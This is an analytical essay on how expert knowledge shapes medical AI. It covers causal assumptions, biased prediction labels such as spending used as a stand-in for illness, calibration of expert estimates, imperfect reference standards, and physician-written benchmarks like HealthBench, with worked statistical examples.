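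Wachter raised the most important objection, which is that patients often don't know which of their symptoms matter, so they may not give AI the facts it needs. He agrees that AI will often beat doctors when someone gives it a carefully prepared set of facts, and that doctors may get in the way when they intervene. But he cited an Oxford study in which AI did much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described the case than when it received a written summary.

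Emanuel and Baker-Butler answered that the laypeople in that study were describing someone else's case, so "the worst headache of my life" could reach the AI as a bad headache. They also pointed to Google's AMIE, which questioned actors playing patients. Expert physicians rated AMIE favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint in 97% of cases, and rated physicians favourably in 50%. Their best reply is the study of 461 real visits, because the AI in that study collected the facts itself. Wachter now says he too expects AI to learn to make sense of messy real cases.

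A reader's comment under Prasad's post develops the objection. In most of the studies, an expert had already assembled the case and checked that it was true, so a doctor reviewing the AI's answer had no false facts to correct. Real records contain many, and the commenter describes one that listed a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate cancer screening. If the commenter is right, the studies overstate how accurate the AI would be in a clinic and understate how useful the reviewer would be, and both errors make the case for removing the doctor look stronger than it is. But a doctor who gets the facts right before the AI sees them may do more good than one who approves its answer afterwards.

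Ranji wants real-world studies that compare patient outcomes from AI alone with those from clinicians, both with and without AI. Emanuel also wants trials in real clinics, and says the lack of rules on approval, liability and payment is holding them back.

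## Experts as the source of assumptions

An AI system contains medical assumptions even if no physician reviews its output. Someone has to decide which facts it uses, what it predicts, and whether a pattern in old records will hold once the system influences treatment. No amount of patient data can settle all of these questions.

### One table, two conclusions

In 1986 a team led by C. R. Charig published success rates for several ways of removing kidney stones. In the table, treatment A is open surgery and treatment B is an operation through a small puncture.

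| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 93% (81 of 87) | 87% (234 of 270) |
| Large stones | 73% (192 of 263) | 69% (55 of 80) |
| All stones | 78% (273 of 350) | 83% (289 of 350) |

Treatment A succeeded more often for small stones and more often for large ones, yet less often overall. This can happen because doctors mostly used A for large stones, which are harder to treat, and B for small ones. To compare the treatments fairly, we can ask how each would have done on all 700 patients, of whom 51% had small stones:

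A: (0.51 × 93.1%) + (0.49 × 73.0%) = 83.3%

B: (0.51 × 86.7%) + (0.49 × 68.8%) = 77.9%

The adjustment almost exactly swaps the two results. With only 700 patients, a gap of five points could be due to chance, but a larger study with the same percentages would show the same reversal.

The same numbers could come from a study in which researchers randomly assign patients to drug A or drug B, and the rows record whether each patient's blood pressure was low or high a month later. Drug B brought blood pressure down in 270 of 350 patients, and drug A in only 87 of 350. Comparing only patients who ended up with the same blood pressure would leave out the main way B helps, so the overall figures are the right ones to use, and B is better.

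So a statistician should adjust for the rows in the first case but not in the second, although the numbers are identical. The decision depends on whether the rows describe something that came before the choice of treatment or something that the treatment changed. No calculation on the table can show which. Someone has to know that surgeons usually see the size of a stone before they choose an operation, and to judge whether size was the only important difference between the two groups. If surgeons also gave A to frailer patients, even the adjusted figures would make A look worse than it is.

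### Drawing the assumptions

A causal diagram shows such assumptions explicitly. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one to another means that changing the first would change the second. Castro, Walker and Glocker use sunlight and skin cancer to explain the basic patterns in *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2020).

Sunlight damages skin cells, and the damage can cause cancer. The damage is a mediator, like blood pressure in the drug example. Sunlight also raises vitamin D levels, so people with more vitamin D tend to have more skin damage, though neither causes the other. Sunlight is a confounder, a common cause of both, as stone size was for the treatment and its success.

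A third pattern is the collider, a common effect of two causes. Suppose two unrelated diseases each affect 10% of people, and a hospital admits only people who have at least one of them. Among its patients, everyone without the first disease has the second, while only 10% of those with the first disease have the second. A researcher who studied only the hospital's records would find a strong link between the two unrelated diseases.

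Whether the middle variable is a mediator or a confounder, the two outer variables are associated, and the association disappears when we compare cases with the same value of the middle one. We therefore can't tell from the kidney-stone table which it is. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus argue in a 2020 *Nature* article, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, that many causal diagrams can fit one data set, so a modeller also needs experiments and expert knowledge. In their example, records of visa decisions could look the same whether or not an applicant's religion affected the outcome.

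In medical imaging, the direction of the causal arrow between an image and its label can depend on how the labels were produced. Castro and colleagues suggest imagining that someone edits the image. Editing a picture of a skin lesion would not change the biopsy result, because the disease causes the lesion's appearance, but it might well change a dermatologist's label of "suspicious", which is based on the image. The direction affects which methods can work. Extra unlabelled images may help software predict the biopsy result, but in theory they provide almost no new information about how a dermatologist labels a given image.

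Diagrams can also reveal problems before anyone trains a model. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate-cancer system trained on sharp research scans of mostly younger men and then used with ordinary scanners on an older population. Because image quality and age vary together, the software may learn that image quality predicts cancer. A radiologist who knows which scanner took the images, and why, could point out this risk, which isn't visible in the images alone.

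### The model that learned asthma was good for you

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks made the best predictions. On one data set they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard formula that adds up weighted facts about a patient. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

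The project also tried a less accurate program that learned rules people could read. One of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Rich Caruana, who worked on the neural network, took the rule to the project's doctors. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that they said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma notice breathing trouble and seek help sooner, and hospitals treat them as high-risk and often send them straight to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

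To use invented figures, suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die when they get intensive care, but 25% would die at home. A model trained on the hospital's records will correctly predict a 5% risk of death for them under intensive care. If the hospital then sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, it will send home the asthmatics, and five times as many of them will die. Testing the model on more of the hospital's records would not reveal the problem, because the asthmatics in those records had intensive care too, so a prediction of 5% would score well.

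The researchers knew ways to fix the asthma problem in the neural network, but they worried about similar faults that nobody had found. For example, if pregnant women also got especially aggressive treatment, the network might recommend sending them home. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could correct that by changing one number.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues analyzed the records of 14,199 of these patients with a newer kind of model, which produces a separate risk graph for each fact and for a few pairs of facts. It scored slightly better than logistic regression (0.858 against 0.843), and people could still read it. The asthma pattern appeared again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. The researchers suspected that patients with those conditions had also received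 earlier or more aggressive care.

The graphs showed other oddities that make sense only to someone who knows how hospitals keep records. In the data, 91% of patients had a heart rate of zero, a code used for both normal and unmeasured rates. Patients without a result for one blood test appeared to be at lower risk, probably because doctors tend not to order it for people who look healthy. Risk also jumped at ages 67 and 86. The researchers wondered whether retirement explained the first jump and different treatment of patients over 85 explained the second, but they could not rule out that the second was an accident of the model.

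Caruana says nobody needs a medical background to question the asthma rule, but explaining it took doctors who knew what happens to asthmatic patients on arrival. If the only model had been a neural network, the doctors' knowledge wouldn't have helped, because nobody would have known what to ask them. A hospital can also check their explanation by counting how many of its asthmatic patients went to intensive care.

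The rule was wrong only for some purposes. An insurer setting money aside for patients' future care needs to know who will survive under normal treatment, and the original model predicts that more accurately. The developers needed to know that their model would change the treatment.

Deleting asthma from the data would not have solved the problem, because a model can partly infer it from other facts, such as wheezing. Caruana recommends keeping the variable, so that the model concentrates the effect in one graph, and then correcting that graph. But the records don't show how high the corrected risk should be. To measure it directly, researchers would have to withhold the usual care from some asthmatic patients, and Caruana says in his slides from the same year that collecting the correct data would be unethical. An expert therefore has to estimate the risk.

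### The label that measured spending

The pneumonia project at least aimed to predict the right outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) traces the fault in another algorithm to what its developers chose to predict. US health systems use commercial software to find patients who need extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. The software in the study ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

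That assumption is partly true, but spending depends on access to care as well as on illness. Black patients in the United States have had less access, so the health system spends less on them than on equally sick White patients. Software that predicts spending accurately will therefore underestimate how ill they are.

Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Care for Black patients cost 12% more per year on average, but they had 58% more active chronic illnesses. The hospital automatically selected patients for extra help if their score was above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8.

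To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced the healthiest White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups at the cutoff were equally ill. This would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

More accurate predictions of cost would not have helped. The researchers found the fault by comparing the scores with diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings. They could do that because they had the software's inputs and predictions and the patients' later health records, data that companies rarely share. They also had to suspect that the relationship between cost and illness might differ by race. The team included people from emergency medicine, public health, health policy and a business school, so it could draw on knowledge of both patients and payments.

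A doctor reviewing one patient at a time would probably have missed this. The hospital asked primary care doctors to consider patients with scores above the 55th percentile, but a single score of 60 doesn't look wrong. The pattern appears only when someone compares many patients with the same score. This is a reason to involve experts when developers choose the label, even if a reviewer will see every output later.

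The software also relied on health systems' assumption that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most from extra help. Some very sick patients may gain little from another appointment, while a moderately sick patient might avoid a hospital stay. Better health data would not test this assumption. Researchers would have to compare similar patients with and without the help.

### Good at choosing, poor at combining

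These cases fit an old finding about what experts do well. The Hodgkin's disease study, in which a formula made better use of pathologists' ratings than the pathologists did, is Hillel Einhorn's *Expert Measurement and Mechanical Combination* (1972). As the title suggests, Einhorn thought experts should make the measurements and a formula should combine them.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes argued that people, especially experts, are much better at selecting and coding information than at combining it. If experts choose the right variables and know whether each one raises or lowers the outcome, a formula that gives each variable equal weight often predicts well.

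A small calculation shows why. Suppose two unrelated facts, measured on the same scale, predict an outcome, and the first really matters twice as much as the second. The best formula uses weights of 2 and 1. The correlation between its predictions and those of another formula with weights *a* and *b* is:

(2a + b) / √(5(a² + b²))

Equal weights of 1 and 1 give 3/√10, or 0.95, so a formula without the real difference in importance keeps 95% of the best formula's correlation with the outcome. Weights of 1 and −1, which have the wrong direction for the second fact, keep only 32%.

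Getting the direction right matters much more here than getting the weight exactly right. In the pneumonia project, the records gave the wrong direction for asthma, and the doctors knew the right one. Equal weights have less of an advantage when one fact matters far more than the rest, or when both very low and very high values are dangerous, as with body temperature.

Equal weights also work well on real data. In 2005, Gottfredson and Snyder compared several formulas for predicting reoffending by young people, building them on 1,924 cases and testing them on 7,552 others. A count of risk factors, which weights each factor equally, correlated at 0.392 with the outcome, compared with 0.397 for a formula with fitted weights and 0.368 for logistic regression.

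The pneumonia study also shows that experts should leave some numerical choices to software. Medical experts on the original project had divided age and other measurements into ranges that seemed clinically meaningful, such as ages 55–63 and 64–68. When Caruana and colleagues trained their newer model on these ranges instead of the exact values, its AUC fell by about 0.01. The experts were right that age matters, but the data were a better guide to how risk changes from year to year.

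### Turning beliefs into numbers

Sometimes no data exist for a number used in a model, and experts can estimate it instead. In Roger Cooke's classical model, which grew out of work on nuclear safety, researchers ask several experts for estimates and give more weight to those who do well on questions with known answers. Researchers have also used this method for volcanic eruptions and foodborne disease.

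For every unknown quantity, each expert gives three figures, which they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The researchers mix the real questions with "seed" questions from the same field, whose answers they know or will soon learn.

If an expert's percentages are right, the true answers to 20 seed questions should fall into the four bands about 1, 9, 9 and 1 times. The accuracy score is the probability that an expert with correct percentages would, by chance, miss this pattern by at least as much as this expert did. A second score, informativeness, is higher for narrower ranges. The expert's weight depends on the product of the two scores. The table shows three invented experts, with accuracy scores calculated using the usual statistical approximation.

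| | Seed answers in each band | Accuracy | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 83% |
| Expert 2 | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 17% |
| Expert 3 | 6, 4, 4, 6 | 0.000001 | 2.0 | 0.000002 | 0% |

Expert 3 gives the narrowest ranges and would probably sound the most confident, but 12 of the 20 true answers fell outside those ranges. The method drops experts whose accuracy is below a cutoff and averages the probabilities of the rest. An expert gets the best expected score in the long run by stating honest beliefs, as with the Brier score.

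Real experts often look like Expert 3. In 33 professional studies done after 2006, 227 of the 320 experts had accuracy scores below 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. But 25 of the 33 studies had at least one expert with an acceptable score. Asking colleagues to pick out the good ones doesn't seem to work. In the few studies that tried it, the experts whom colleagues ranked higher tended to have worse measured performance.

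Weighting by performance gave the best combined result in 26 of the 33 studies, equal weights in three, and another kind of average in four. This comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the same seed questions set the weights and tested the result. When researchers set the weights on some of the questions and tested them on the others, performance weights still did better than equal weights, but by less. Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who use the method professionally.

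The insulin controller's safety proof relied on a range of this kind, and Cooke's method could have shown which clinicians tend to give ranges that are too narrow. But if the seed questions had all been about adults, a clinician could have scored perfectly and still been badly wrong about a small child. The method tests how well experts judge quantities like those in the seed questions, so somebody has to decide whether the quantity being estimated is similar enough to them.

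### When experts have the causes wrong

In some parts of medicine, experts have often been wrong about causes. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, believing this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials then showed that less drastic operations worked as well. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to prevent the disease. Those who took the supplements had more lung cancer and more deaths than those who did not, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

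A plausible explanation can make such errors harder to find. For example, a model gets worse if a developer changes its graph for chest pain because of a doctor's convincing but false explanation about early treatment.

So designers should test an expert's causal claim where they can. They can start by checking whether the decision depends on it. In the invented pneumonia example, the doctors don't need to know that exactly 25% of asthmatic patients would die at home, because any figure above the hospital's 8% cutoff leads to admission. If one expert says 15% and another says 40%, the patients are admitted either way.

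Where the decision does depend on the claim, an experiment is better evidence than an opinion. In *AI as an intervention*, Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should start from the health outcome they want to improve and measure how using the AI changes it. A hospital could randomly assign clinics to use a new model or keep their current practice, then compare what happens to the patients. This would test all the model's assumptions together, including those that nobody wrote down. If the results were bad, the experiment would not show which assumption was wrong, and the hospital would need its experts to work that out.

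### Can software supply the assumptions?

Causal discovery algorithms try to find the arrows in a causal diagram from data. A typical one starts by linking every pair of variables. It removes a link if the association disappears when other variables are held fixed, then looks for colliders, which leave a recognisable pattern. This often produces several possible diagrams instead of one. In the kidney-stone study, for example, treatment, size and success would all remain associated even if the study were large enough to make its percentages exact, so the algorithm could not remove any link. All six possible causal orders of these variables would fit the data equally well. An algorithm can choose among them only if someone adds an assumption, such as which variable came first.

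Language models can do more, because their training text includes what people know about kidney stones. *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (Kıcıman et al., 2023) reported that a method based on GPT-4 identified the correct direction of cause and effect for 97% of the pairs of variables in a standard test. The questions named the variables, so the model could draw on general knowledge. The test was public, and some of the answers may have been in the model's training data.

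Jin and colleagues removed this advantage in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023). They gave 17 language models only the statistical relations between variables with names such as A and B, and the models did little better than chance. Those models are now several generations old, and newer ones may do much better. But when the statistics fit several causal diagrams, even a perfect model could not tell from the data which one is correct.

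A language model that proposes a diagram is therefore mostly passing on assumptions that people have written down. This can be useful, because the model might suggest a confounder that a small team had forgotten, and it costs less than a panel of specialists. A current model would probably give the doctors' explanation if asked about the asthma rule, but the case is so well known that this would prove little. Its training data is less likely to include the fact that one hospital codes a normal heart rate as zero, because the people who know this may never have published it. A model could also have repeated the surgeons' theory about breast cancer, since textbooks once taught it.

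A more general objection is that large models keep succeeding without knowledge built in by experts. Image classifiers can learn their own features from labelled photographs, and the best Go programs no longer need to learn from human games. This is good evidence against making experts describe every feature of a diseased retina. However, a Go program can try any move millions of times because the rules of the game determine the result, while a model trained on hospital records has data only on the treatments that doctors chose.

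More records of the same kind would make the estimate of asthmatic patients' risk more precise but would not correct it, because nearly all of those patients would have had the same intensive care. Detailed treatment records would help only if some asthmatic patients had gone without intensive care, and doctors would probably have chosen the mildest cases for that. Someone who knows how the doctors chose would still have to judge whether those patients' outcomes can be used to estimate the risk for the rest.

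## Experts as the source of validation data

Developers need cases with known answers to test whether a model works, and in medicine experts usually provide those answers. Wrong answers can make a good model fail the test or let a bad one pass.

### How researchers settle on an answer

The cheapest reference standard is one doctor's reading, but it includes every mistake that doctor makes. Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (2026) call unreliable labels the "first and perhaps most fundamental flaw" in medical machine learning in their editorial *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*. They point out that many diagnoses are provisional, specialists disagree, and even laboratory results vary. They also criticise researchers who want realistic patient records as inputs but treat the labels as if they came from a clean experiment. The "almost all" in their title is a judgement, since they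 don't count how many models have faulty labels.

With several readers, researchers can take a majority vote. They can also have two people read each case and ask a senior colleague to settle disagreements. The most thorough method is adjudication by discussion, in which readers first grade alone and then talk through every disagreement until they reach a consensus.

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared voting with discussion. In the Google study, three retina specialists graded 1,813 usable photographs for diabetic retinopathy. After discussion, they agreed that 210 showed moderate or worse disease. Working alone, each had caught between 74% and 82% of these. Their majority vote had caught 88%, missing 25 that they identified only through discussion.

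Many disagreements were about tiny marks. A red dot may be a microaneurysm or a small hemorrhage, and the difference can decide whether the disease is graded mild or moderate. Dust on the camera lens can look like either. The specialists also found gaps in the official definitions and agreed on more precise ones. All three said they had graded more precisely than doctors usually do in practice.

The choice of standard also affected which model looked better. When the researchers gave their software sharper images, its AUC for detecting mild or worse disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus, but barely changed against the majority vote. By majority vote, 58 of the 125 photographs that the consensus graded as mild showed no disease. Software that found disease in those photographs would have scored lower against the vote, which probably explains why the improvement hardly showed.

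Discussion takes a lot of specialists' time. Krause and colleagues used it for only 3,737 of the photographs they developed the software with, about 0.2%, and kept ordinary grades for the rest. Using this small set to choose the model's settings was enough to improve the model substantially. But the specialists discussed only the photographs they disagreed about, so any mistake all three made stayed in the reference standard.

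A biopsy gives evidence that doesn't come from the image. Castro and colleagues warn that a model trained on labels people read off images will learn to copy the labelling rather than detect the disease. Biopsy labels reduce that risk, but pathologists also disagree, especially about atypia. Patients whose scans look normal rarely have a biopsy, so a test based on biopsies reveals little about the cancers that doctors missed.

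Researchers can also wait and see who develops the disease. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* assumes that a recorded diagnosis of bowel cancer is almost never false but that the records miss some cases. A model that correctly flags one of those missed cancers will appear to have raised a false alarm. Cabitza and colleagues recommend using post-mortem diagnoses where they exist, though few patients have them.

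### How a perfect model can score 67%

Suppose 1,000 people take a test for a disease that 10% of them have. One reader, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, supplies the reference standard.

| | Reader says diseased | Reader says healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really diseased | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Really healthy | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

A perfect model flags exactly the 100 people who have the disease. But the researchers, relying on the reader's labels, believe that 135 people have it, and the model has flagged only 90 of those. Its apparent sensitivity is 90 / 135, or 67%, because the 45 healthy people whom the reader mislabelled count as missed cases. A model that copied all the reader's mistakes would have an apparent sensitivity of 100%.

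Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, gives general formulas for this effect. For a perfect model, where *p* is the prevalence, the formula for sensitivity becomes:

apparent sensitivity = (p × reader's sensitivity) / (p × reader's sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − reader's specificity))

The distortion gets worse as the disease gets rarer. At a prevalence of 1%, a perfect model scored against the same reader's labels would appear to have a sensitivity of 15%, because most of the people labelled as diseased would be healthy.

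A majority vote of three such readers does much better. The vote finds a diseased patient if all three readers do, or if exactly two do, which can happen in three ways:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

It wrongly labels a healthy person as diseased with a probability of:

0.05³ + 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.00725

The vote therefore labels about 97.2 diseased and 6.5 healthy people as diseased. The perfect model flags 97.2 of those 103.7, so its apparent sensitivity is 94%. Both calculations multiply the readers' probabilities, which is valid only if the readers' errors are independent.

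Someone who knows the reader's error rates can calculate a model's true scores from its apparent ones. In Sherwin's example, a test appears to have a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 80%. Its true figures are 91% and 86% if the reference standard has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, but 85% and 100% if the reference standard has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 90%. The correction therefore depends on how accurately the reader's errors are estimated. It also assumes that the test and the reader make their mistakes independently, which Sherwin considers reasonable if they work in different ways.

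When a test and its reference standard miss the same patients, the test can look better than it is. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example with a reference test that finds only half of cases. Suppose 200 people have typhoid and a new test finds 160 of them, a true sensitivity of 80%. If the two tests tend to detect the same patients, the new one might find 96 of the 100 cases that the reference test found and 64 of the 100 that it missed. Researchers who count only the cases that the reference test found will report a sensitivity of 96%.

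### When readers make the same mistakes

The retinal study has enough detail to check whether readers' errors are independent. The three specialists each wrongly flagged less than 1% of the 1,603 photographs without moderate or worse disease. If their errors had been independent, we would expect a majority of them to wrongly flag 0.3 photographs, but a majority wrongly flagged 10. Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and a majority of them wrongly flagged 31, when we would expect 1 or 2 if their errors had been independent.

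The missed cases, unlike the false alarms, were close to what chance would produce. If the readers had erred independently, the specialists' majority would have been expected to miss 28 of the 210 diseased photographs, and it missed 25. The ophthalmologists' majority would have been expected to miss 32, and it missed 34. In this study, readers seem to have overlooked disease more or less at random but to have raised false alarms about the same photographs. Shared false alarms make sense because a speck of dust that looks like a lesion to one reader will probably look like one to the others, and because some of the photographs showed mild disease close to the border with moderate.

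False alarms cause most of the drop in the perfect model's apparent sensitivity in the worked example. If all three readers wrongly flag the same 45 healthy people, the vote labels 142.2 people as diseased, of whom only 97.2 are. The model's apparent sensitivity falls to 97.2 / 142.2, or 68%, so adding two readers barely improves the estimate.

### Estimating error rates without knowing the truth

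In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate each reader's error rates without knowing any of the correct answers. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they wanted to work out patients' true responses from recorded answers that might be wrong. Researchers now use the method to combine labels from many annotators. It has four steps:

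1. Guess the answer for every scan, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as the truth, and calculate the prevalence and each reader's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use these figures to calculate the probability that each scan shows disease.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing. From the second round on, a scan with a 23% probability of disease counts as 0.23 of a diseased scan and 0.77 of a healthy one.

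Suppose readers A, B and C each look at 1,000 scans, and the majority vote labels 93 as diseased. Reader A flagged 88.2% of those 93 and 2.43% of the other 907. Readers B and C each flagged 74.2% and 8.9%. Step 3 then compares two explanations for a scan that only A flagged. The scan may show disease that B and C both missed, or it may be healthy and A made a mistake:

diseased: 0.093 × 0.882 × 0.258 × 0.258 = 0.0055

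healthy: 0.907 × 0.0243 × 0.911 × 0.911 = 0.0183

The probability of disease is 0.0055 / (0.0055 + 0.0183), or 23%. The table shows the same calculation for every combination of answers, both after one round and after the figures stop changing.

| Who flagged the scan | Scans | Probability of disease after one round | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 34 | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| A and one other | 48 | 90% | 97% |
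| B and C, but not A | 11 | 46% | 21% |
| A alone | 22 | 23% | 73% |
| B alone or C alone | 162 | 3% | 2% |
| Nobody | 723 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The method ends with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 99% for A, and about 59% and 90% for each of B and C. It now overturns the majority vote both when A alone flags a scan and when B and C flag one without A, because the other readers agree with A's flags more often than with each other's. For example, B flagged 58 of the 104 scans that A flagged, but only 45 of the 150 that C flagged.

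The method assumes that, once we know whether a scan shows disease, one reader's answer doesn't help predict another's. Suppose B copies C, as a dishonest labeller might. The method can then fit the data perfectly by treating their shared answer as the truth. It gives B and C perfect scores and counts each of A's correct disagreements with them as an error. Honest readers can cause a milder version of this problem, because difficult scans mislead several people at once. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes that the basic model does not account for how hard each case is.

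Newer latent class models allow the errors of some tests to be related. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated* applied such models to five tests for campylobacter, a bacterial infection, on samples from 623 patients. The usual reference standard, growing the bacteria in a laboratory, misses some infections, so it made the newer tests look less accurate than they were. The best-fitting model allowed related errors among the three tests that relied on similar chemistry. Understanding why those three might fail together required someone who knew how the tests worked.

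### Can unreliable experts test a better machine?

People who want to replace doctors with software often cite doctors' mistakes, then use doctors' labels to prove that the software is better. This looks circular, because if doctors are as unreliable as they claim, doctors' labels are a poor test of software meant to outperform them. The objection is partly right. The software is marked wrong whenever it disagrees with a label, even if it is correct, so it cannot appear more accurate than its reference standard.

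Outcome data avoid much of the problem. In the IDx-DR trial, cross-sectional scans showed swelling that experts had missed in the photographs, and in the Hodgkin's disease study the researchers knew how long each patient had lived. A machine that predicts such results better than doctors has outperformed them on a standard that doesn't depend on their opinion. But outcomes can take years to appear, and treatment changes them, as it did for the asthmatic patients with pneumonia.

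When there are no outcome data, a panel of experts can still test whether a machine is better than one expert. The panel can have more time, better images and more chance to discuss cases than a doctor in a busy clinic. Against the specialists' consensus, the Google software had a sensitivity of 97%, well above that of any single specialist. Its specificity was lower, at 92% compared with 99%, partly because the researchers had set it to catch as much disease as possible. They concluded that it was roughly as good as an individual specialist. This test could have shown that the software was better than each specialist alone, but not better than the three together.

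A model can also become more accurate than the people who labelled its training data. If labellers miss a certain kind of lesion at random 20% of the time, four in five images of it still have the right label, and the model can learn the correct label because it is the most common. But if the labellers all mistake the same dust for a lesion, the model will learn to make the same mistake.

A comparison between doctors and software can be unfair if only one of them shares errors with the reference standard used to judge both. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports simulations in which an imperfect reference standard strongly biased the estimated difference between two tests only when one test shared the standard's errors and the other did not. A panel of doctors used as the standard may favour the doctors being tested, because the two groups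 had similar training. If the same panel also labelled the software's training data, it may favour the software instead. Developers can reduce the second risk by using different experts to label the training and test data.

Asking new experts to review only the cases where software disagrees with the panel can only raise the software's score, because nobody re-examines the cases that the software and the panel both got wrong. A fairer review would also include a random sample of the cases on which they agreed and would hide which answer came from the software.

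For some questions, there are no outcomes to check and experts don't agree. For example, doctors may differ about how strongly to urge a worried patient to seek care that day, and often nobody finds out whether the advice helped. Cabitza and colleagues recommend that researchers model this uncertainty instead of reducing it to a single label. If 6 of 10 doctors would send the patient to a clinic, researchers can record 60% in the reference standard. A developer can then show that the software agrees with doctors about as well as they agree with each other, but not that it gives better advice than they do.

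### Benchmarks written by physicians

Most tests of medical language models are hard to score because an open question about health rarely has one correct answer. For OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, physicians defined in advance what makes a good answer. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), the benchmark contains 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries helped to develop it. Each conversation has its own rubric, a list of criteria worth positive or negative points. An answer might gain points for telling the user to call an ambulance and lose points for suggesting a dangerous drug. Its score is its total points divided by the maximum possible.

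OpenAI also asked physicians to judge whether particular answers met particular criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements, covering 29,511 cases with two to five physicians each. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, but much of their agreement in the rest could be due to chance, because they judged 77% of criteria to be met. If every case had exactly two physicians, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be a little under 0.4.

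About 82% of the variation in physicians' judgements depended on the particular case. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and differences between individual physicians, such as how strict they were, for only 2.4%. Physicians mostly agreed about very good and very bad answers and split on those in between. Missing information or ambiguous wording in the conversation made the odds of disagreement about 2.5 times higher, but real medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Clearer cases should therefore reduce disagreement, though Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that missing information and ambiguous wording explain only about 3% of the variation in it.

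Physicians from one country may also write criteria that are wrong elsewhere. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, changing details such as emergency numbers, drugs and guidelines. With only the drug's name replaced, one original criterion would have penalised a true statement about the ingredients of a Japanese cough syrup. On the changed criteria, 17.7% of verdicts differed between the adapted version and a plain translation, compared with 7.3% when the same answers were simply graded again. Even after the adaptation, two physicians judging the same answers agreed only 75.6% of the time (kappa 0.51).

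Language models now outscore physicians on some of these tests. The Decoder reports that by April 2025, answers from two OpenAI models scored higher on HealthBench than answers written by physicians. In 2026 OpenAI released a harder test, HealthBench Professional, and a version of ChatGPT for clinicians. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, the clinician version scored 59.0 on the new test, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7.

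Physicians can do badly on a test physicians wrote because listing what a good answer should contain is different from writing one, and OpenAI notes that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies. A rubric that rewards each item mentioned also favors models that write long, thorough answers. OpenAI built both the test and the winning product. On a Chinese benchmark, *MedRealMM* (2026), physicians who had time to deliberate scored higher than the best language model. The two results may differ because of the questions, the models or the physicians, so neither settles whether models give better medical advice than physicians.

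### Language models as graders

Checking thousands of answers against a dozen criteria each would take physicians far too long, so developers usually have another language model do the grading, and physicians mostly contribute the criteria. HealthBench used GPT-4.1 as the grader, and Borgohain and Mariathas report that it agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, with both rates in the range of 55% to 75%. According to OpenAI figures cited in *Health-SCORE* (2026), GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians matched or exceeded the average physician's agreement with colleagues in five of seven subject areas.

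A grader can often agree with physicians without being useful. Because physicians judge 77% of HealthBench's criteria to be met, a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, therefore reports separately how often each candidate grader recognised the criteria that physicians had marked as not met. Graders can also be too harsh. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of 2,500 Chinese cases, GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met than either of two independent expert groups did.

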